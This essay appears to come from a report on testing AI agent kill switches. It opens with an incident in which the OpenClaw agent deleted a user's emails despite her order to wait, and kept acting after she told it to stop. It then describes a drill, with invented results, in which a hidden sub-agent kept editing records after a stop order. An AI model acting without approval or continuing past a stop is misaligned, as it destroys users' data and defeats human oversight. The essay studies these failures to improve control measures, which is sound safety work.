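In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails anyway. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and ended every process.

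The same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained so much text that the agent program compressed its earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an instruction in the agent's permanent memory file would have survived the compression. The model would still have had to follow it.

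OpenClaw had a remote stop. Other users told Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, but according to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026), her screenshots show only longer phrases, and the story rests on her own account.

A person in a hurry shouldn't have to remember an exact word. The phone needed a stop button that bypassed the conversation and blocked the agent's access to the mailbox. Yue's task also required only read access. If the mail service had blocked the agent from deleting or archiving anything, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

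### The missing success story

It is hard to find well-documented cases in which an operator prevented further harm during an incident by narrowing an agent's permissions while it kept working. OpenAI tried this with its restrictions in early July, but they failed. A 2020 Italian court case comes closer to success. The court held that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to be changed. This was a change to a running service, but it involved neither an agent nor an emergency intervention.

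The shortage of examples doesn't show that narrowing fails, because companies have little reason to publicise it when it works. For example, a gateway might block one suspicious payment while the agent moves on to the next invoice. Perez's categories also don't separate partial stops from full ones. For now, the evidence for narrowing comes mainly from controlled tests, so a company has to produce its own evidence.

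### How to test a switch

Yue's small inbox shows why a stand-down drill needs a realistic load. During the drill, the invoice agent should handle as much text and traffic as it does at the end of the month. Some drills should take place at night or while the usual operator is away. Others should include gradual drift over a long task, because OpenAI warns that monitoring single actions can miss it.

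The company should measure:

- **Time to halt:** the time from the order to the last action that takes effect, including actions by sub-agents. The slowest result matters more than the average.
- **Reach:** the share of processes and credentials that the order disables. Testers need to know the true total, so they should start a counted number of each and leave some off the operator's list.
- **Actions after the order:** the number of payments, edits and emails that still go through, according to the records of the bank, database and mail server.
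- **False trips:** the number of needless interruptions in ordinary operation and the length of each.
- **Recovery time:** the time until the fallback is working, and the time until the agent is safely back in service.

A few successful drills prove little about rare failures. If a switch fails with probability f, it passes n independent drills in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

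f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Few companies could run 300 full drills, but software can test one part of the switch several times a day. For example, it can send the gateway a payment under an expired lease and check that the payment is rejected. Full drills can then focus on what these tests miss, such as whether the bank answers its emergency number.

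### A sample drill for the invoice agent

The results below are invented. At 10:06, a colleague reports a suspicious payment that the monitor missed. The operator logs in and orders a full stop at 10:10. The test setup has six processes and four credentials. One process is a sub-agent that isn't on the operator's list.

| Measure | Target | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to order | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
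| Time from order to last completed action | 10 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Processes stopped | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Credentials disabled | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Payments sent after the order | 0 | 0, with 30 held in the queue |
| Supplier records edited after the order | 0 | 4 |
| False trips in the previous four weeks | 4 at most | 3 |
| Time until the clerk starts paying | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time until the agent is back in full service | 8 hours | 6 hours |

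The queue held all 30 payments made since the 10:00 run, worth €12,000, so the company lost no money. But the drill failed because the unlisted sub-agent had its own copy of the database credential and used it to edit four supplier records before the credential expired. The fix is to keep the credential in the gateway and have the database reject connections from anywhere else.

The clerk started late because nobody could find the protected copy of the supplier records. By then, about 150 more invoices were waiting. Keeping a link to that copy in the emergency instructions would easily prevent this delay. The three false trips had narrowed the agent's permissions and cost about €100 each, which is too little to justify a less sensitive trigger.

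After making these repairs, the company should repeat the drill, then run it again with different details, because a team that practises only one scenario may memorise where the hidden sub-agent is without learning how to find one.

### What developers and evaluators have published

Published tests often examine one part of stopping an AI system. For example, Biyani and colleagues measured whether models comply with a request to stop, and Dobrin and Chmiel measured whether a safety kernel refuses changes. Neither test shows how long a company would take to find and halt every copy of an agent.

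In its August report, OpenAI promises to run automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and to have its own models continuously attack its research systems. The stopping times it has published come from real incidents rather than tests. The 20 September incident exposed the faulty automatic stop, which a drill could have revealed without an agent being on the internet.

Governments are beginning to ask for such checks. Stan reports that California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. A check that only confirms the switch exists would have missed the fault at OpenAI. Officials would need to see a running system stopped under load, how long it took to halt, and every action it completed after the stop command.
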